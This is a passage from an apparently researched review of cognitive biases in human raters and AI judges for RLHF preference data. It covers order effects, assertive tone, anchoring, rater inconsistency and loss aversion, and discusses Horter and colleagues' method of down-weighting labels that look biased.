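*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset for training reward models in which three to five raters usually compared each pair of answers. The second answer won 41.6% of the comparisons and the first won 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. This may be because raters remember the later answer better or, as Wang and colleagues point out, because stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Before comparing the answers, the raters had scored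 each one for helpfulness, and those scores favored the second answer by a similar margin. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because the raters could already see both answers when they gave them.

The gap is small even if order explains all of it. In Xing's formula for raters with limited attention, the gap corresponds to a default tendency η of about 0.13 toward the second answer, which can change the result of a close comparison but not a clear one. If developers randomize the order, this tendency adds noise without favoring either answer.

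The order of options affects choices more when people have little else to base them on. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position, and people explained their choices by citing differences that didn't exist. Asking raters for their reasons is therefore a poor way to detect this bias.

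### Confident tone and first impressions

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found a much larger effect when they gave language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked some of the answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error.

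| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked errors in cautious answers three times as often as in assertive ones, but the researchers found errors in 12.5% of cautious answers and 24.6% of assertive ones. The researchers checked at most about 60 answers in each style, so that difference could be due to chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the larger gap between the two groups' ratings of assertive answers, only 2.2% of which the crowdworkers marked as containing errors. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased, and suggest that the cautious answers contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

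More ratings wouldn't solve this problem if most raters lean the same way. A reward model would learn to favor assertive answers, and the chatbot would learn to write them. Some preliminary evidence supports this. At the same rated quality, Meta's Llama 2, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model trained on preference scores by another method. The two models also differed in other ways, though.

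Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt, as an attention check. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly formed a low opinion of the answer, which then influenced their other ratings. This is similar to the anchoring that Horter and colleagues describe in physicians.

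A checklist can change what raters pay attention to. One group of crowdworkers checked answers for ten types of error before giving an overall score, and another gave only the overall score. The errors found with the checklist predicted the first group's scores better than the second's. Hosking and colleagues call this priming, but it differs from the priming experiments that failed to replicate, because the checklist gave people relevant things to look for. Raters without a checklist penalized answers far more for refusing a reasonable request than for making a factual error. A developer who cares about accuracy might therefore want a checklist to influence raters.

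### Instructions and the wording of the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people express their preferences without changing what they value. They taught participants a grid game in which players lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Participants then compared short paths that might stop before the goal.

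Suppose two paths each take three moves. The coin path picks up a coin but ends eight moves from the goal, and the direct path picks up nothing but ends two moves away. The coin path has scored −2 points so far and the direct path −3, so someone who counts only those points prefers the coin path. Someone who also considers what can happen next prefers the direct path, because its best possible final score is 45, compared with 40 for the coin path.

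Asking people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved their choices toward counting only the points so far. The shift was statistically significant but small, and each group had only nine people. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference compared with the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?". Teaching people to calculate one of the two quantities, or displaying it next to each path, had a stronger effect. But people who learned to judge a path against the best possible play didn't carry this over to a new game, possibly because the calculation was tiring.

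The rewards inferred from these choices usually led to better play when the raters' question or training matched the learning method's assumptions. So a developer can reduce misspecification by changing the rating task as well as the formula. The experiments used paths in a game. For chatbots, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to matter most when raters judge long exchanges instead of single answers.

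Commercial raters also receive instructions about what a good answer is. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) examines OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onward and compares RLHF with survey research and content moderation. It argues that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behavior, then filter out or merge their disagreements. The paper did not measure raters, but its argument suggests that a consistent lean in the labels may come from the instructions. For example, if the guidelines favor cautious medical advice, the labels may look risk-averse even if the raters aren't.

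Raters may also change their answers because they know an AI will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Lauren Treiman and others in which people sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach a system norms they wanted it to follow. Milli and Dragan's work on teaching suggests that a method could misread such labels.

### AI suggestions and unstable ratings

Studies of people who label text with help from an AI are the closest parallel to a classic anchoring experiment. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators agreed with a language model's labels 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they saw its suggestions first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found a similar shift among crowdworkers, who mostly considered the suggestions helpful.

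*The LLM Effect* describes the shift as anchoring. Some of the shift may be sensible, since a suggestion can point out something the annotator missed. These annotators also chose among many possible labels, so a suggestion could influence them more than it could in a choice between two answers.

A rater's judgment can also vary without any suggestion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines repeated ratings by the same person. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100. In a dataset of harm ratings, people often scored two differently worded versions of the same request. Their scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, though this figure is based on only three pairs of requests.

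Random error would mostly cancel out over many raters, but this inconsistency did not. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests. Removing any group of raters would change some close verdicts, and someone who scores nearly everything at 100 will look consistent without being careful. The result shows that the verdicts depend on which raters are included, but it doesn't establish that the consistent raters are right.

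### Loss aversion and discounting in raters

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists risk aversion and myopia among the biases that could influence raters, but it relies on general psychological research and doesn't measure either. There seems to be no published estimate of λ for people who rate AI answers, and none of the rater studies described here estimated a discount rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues' question about which value curve describes raters is therefore still open.

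An ordinary comparison between two answers couldn't reveal λ anyway. Suppose two answers differ only in that the longer one contains an extra fact worth 1. A rater who takes the shorter answer as the reference point counts the fact as a gain of 1, while a rater who takes the longer answer as the reference point counts its omission as a loss of λ. Under the Boltzmann rule, the log-odds of preferring the longer answer are β in the first case and βλ in the second. An observer who doesn't know the reference point therefore can't tell a loss-averse rater from a more reliable one.

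Researchers could set the reference point themselves by telling half the raters that the shorter answer is the current version and the other half that the longer one is. With β = 1 and λ = 2, 73% of raters in the first group would prefer the longer answer, compared with 88% in the second. Without loss aversion, both figures would be 73%. But raters who simply like to keep the current version would produce a similar gap, so the test would need another condition to rule this out. The same ambiguity affects experiments in which people refuse bets.

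The closest evidence on short-sightedness comes from the grid game. When people were given no special training or wording, a model that accounts for where a path leads fit their choices better than one that includes only the points so far. This is slight evidence against extreme short-sightedness in raters, but nobody in the game had to wait for a reward, so the experiment didn't test discounting.

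### An audit of raters' working conditions

Some companies ask raters to read distressing material for long periods, which could gradually change the raters' judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Their paper gives five predictions and a plan for testing them, but reports no data.

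Strain on raters might bias a reward model toward supportive answers. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 20% of labels come from raters under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive answer. If raters would otherwise be evenly split, the supportive answer wins 53% of comparisons, and a reward model scores it 0.12 higher than the other answer. RLHF can amplify this difference. If the penalty for drifting from the reference model has a weight of 0.1, the best possible model under that penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the supportive answer rather than the other one by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

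Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. Shared conditions can also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

The proposed pilot study would compare the emotional style of three versions of Tulu 3 8B, a publicly available model, from successive stages of its training. It could show whether the style measures are reliable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that it could not show that raters' strain caused any difference between the versions, which would require data about the raters or a controlled experiment. They also note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with much less from people who compare answers.

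### Lowering β for labels that look biased

Horter and colleagues have the most direct proposal for correcting raters' labels. Their judge, a language model, estimates the probability D that the answer a rater chose reflects a cognitive bias, and the label's β falls as D rises. For the larger of their two datasets, the formula was

β = logistic(30 × (0.4 − D)).

A label with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets a β of 0.05. The formula therefore ignores suspicious labels almost entirely, rather than reducing their influence gradually.

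Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses an unbiased answer. Let d be the reward of the unbiased answer minus that of the biased one. If β is 1 for every label, the reward model fits the labels best when d = ln(1/3) = −1.1, so it scores the biased answer higher. Now suppose the judge's estimates lead to a β of 0.1 for the three biased labels and 0.9 for the unbiased one. Training then maximizes

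3 × log(logistic(−0.1d)) + log(logistic(0.9d)),

which is highest when d is about +1.7. The reward model now scores the unbiased answer higher, although three of the four raters rejected it.

The sign of d depends on a weighted vote, with each label's β as its weight. Here the unbiased answer gets 0.9 votes and the biased one gets 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. If ten raters had chosen the biased answer, it would have won with 1.0 votes. As with the smoker, lowering β by the same factor for every label never changes the winner.

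This also explains why the judge has to consider the chosen answer and not just the question. Horter and colleagues tried a version that lowered β according to how strongly a question invites bias. All labels for the same question then had equal weight, so the model followed the majority. It answered only 9.4% of questions correctly on BRU, their smaller dataset, about the same as without any correction.

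For the main tests, they labeled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune Mistral 7B, a small language model. The larger dataset, CogBias, covered 29 biases in these tests. On it, the fine-tuned model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the original model. Models trained on the same labels with a fixed β scored about 1.8%, because they had learned to give the biased answer. On BRU, the method scored 49.2%, compared with about 10% for a fixed β, but the test had only 21 questions.

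### How much the judge decides

The improvement depended heavily on whether the judge could recognize the bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types where the judge's accuracy was below 55%, close to guessing, the gain was at most 1 percentage point.

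Another test suggests that the raters' labels contributed little. Horter and colleagues trained a model on data with one biased and one unbiased label for each question. Such labels contain no information about which answer is right, yet the model chose the correct answer 82.7% of the time, almost the same as the judge's own accuracy of 82.2% on a separate set of comparisons. The researchers compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with a model trained directly on the judge's verdicts, so it is unclear whether the method recovers the raters' real preferences or mostly replaces them with the judge's.

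Horter and colleagues created the biased labels in these experiments themselves, without human raters, and every comparison had an answer they treated as correct. They used these answers to choose the settings in the formula for β. For CogBias, they also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores for those types. A developer with ordinary preference data would not have such answers to use for tuning.

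Many questions about values have no correct answer. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a person who rated a chatbot's neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" twice, giving it 87 points one time and 54 the other. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, so a judge that labeled one of these ratings as biased would be choosing between two reasonable standards. The same problem arises with loss aversion.

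Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences may be paternalistic. They reply that their method reinterprets choices only in situations where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts may help people who have little time, but that developers shouldn't pass them on to a model whose advice people may accept without much question.

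This reply is convincing for the Linda problem if raters understand the problem as a question about probability. It is less convincing for the sunk cost fallacy, which is also in the BRU dataset. Someone who goes to a football game because they paid for the ticket might be reasoning badly, or might dislike waste. Experiments can show that people reliably behave this way, but not that they are wrong to do so.

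### Biases of AI judges

An AI judge is a poor check on human biases if it shares them. Horter and colleagues themselves cite *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, a 2025 paper by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder. If the paper's finding applies to AI judges, they may be least reliable on moral questions, where it is also hardest to say which answer is correct.

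The order of the answers affects some AI judges much more than it affected the human raters in *PARIKSHA*. In *FiRE* (2026), AI judges compared English-to-Chinese translations on qualities such as fluency, and more than 30% of their verdicts changed when the translations switched places. Combining several qualities into one decision reduced the problem. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports that AI judges agreed with human preferences 63.0% of the time when the human favorite came first and 69.3% when it came second.

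Other judges show little of this bias. The AI judge in *PARIKSHA* was as consistent as the human raters, at over 90%. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five answers at a time, so each position should have won 20% of the time if order didn't matter. The actual rates ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%. A new judge may be more biased, but a developer can easily test it by swapping the answers. For CogBias, Horter and colleagues asked the judge about each pair in both orders and combined the results.

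Anchoring is harder to avoid. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found that an LLM judge's ratings moved toward earlier scores shown only as background information. They also tested judges on business data that people had labeled with the correct categories. Showing the judge an earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and changed 10.2% of its correct judgments to the wrong label. This is a risk for any system that shows the judge the rater's choice before asking whether the choice was biased.

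A judge's own earlier scores can have a similar effect. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4 scored summaries for coherence and for consistency with the source in a single response. The two scores correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human raters. GPT-4 is now an old model, but asking for each score separately is a simple precaution with any judge.

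Loss aversion seems to be weaker in language models than in most experiments with people. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fitted prospect theory to the choices of nine models and found loss-aversion coefficients (λ) from 0.88 to 1.59. A model judge with a λ near 1 might label a loss-averse rater as biased only because the rater gives losses more weight than the judge does.

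Larger models may be better at recognizing mistakes about probability than at deciding which preferences are mistaken. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested several generations of models, the newest now about two years old, on classic psychology questions. On ten questions about beliefs, such as how to update on new evidence, larger and more advanced models usually gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. On six questions about preferences, including some from the 1979 prospect theory paper, the trend reversed. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, and the older Claude 2 to one.

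Bini and colleagues suspect that RLHF made the models' preferences more human, but they did not test this. Telling a model to think like a rational investor made its answers modestly more rational on both kinds of question. The instruction defined rationality as following expected utility theory, which doesn't measure gains and losses from a reference point. A judge given this instruction would therefore tend to classify loss aversion as an error, even when a rater really does care more about losses than gains.
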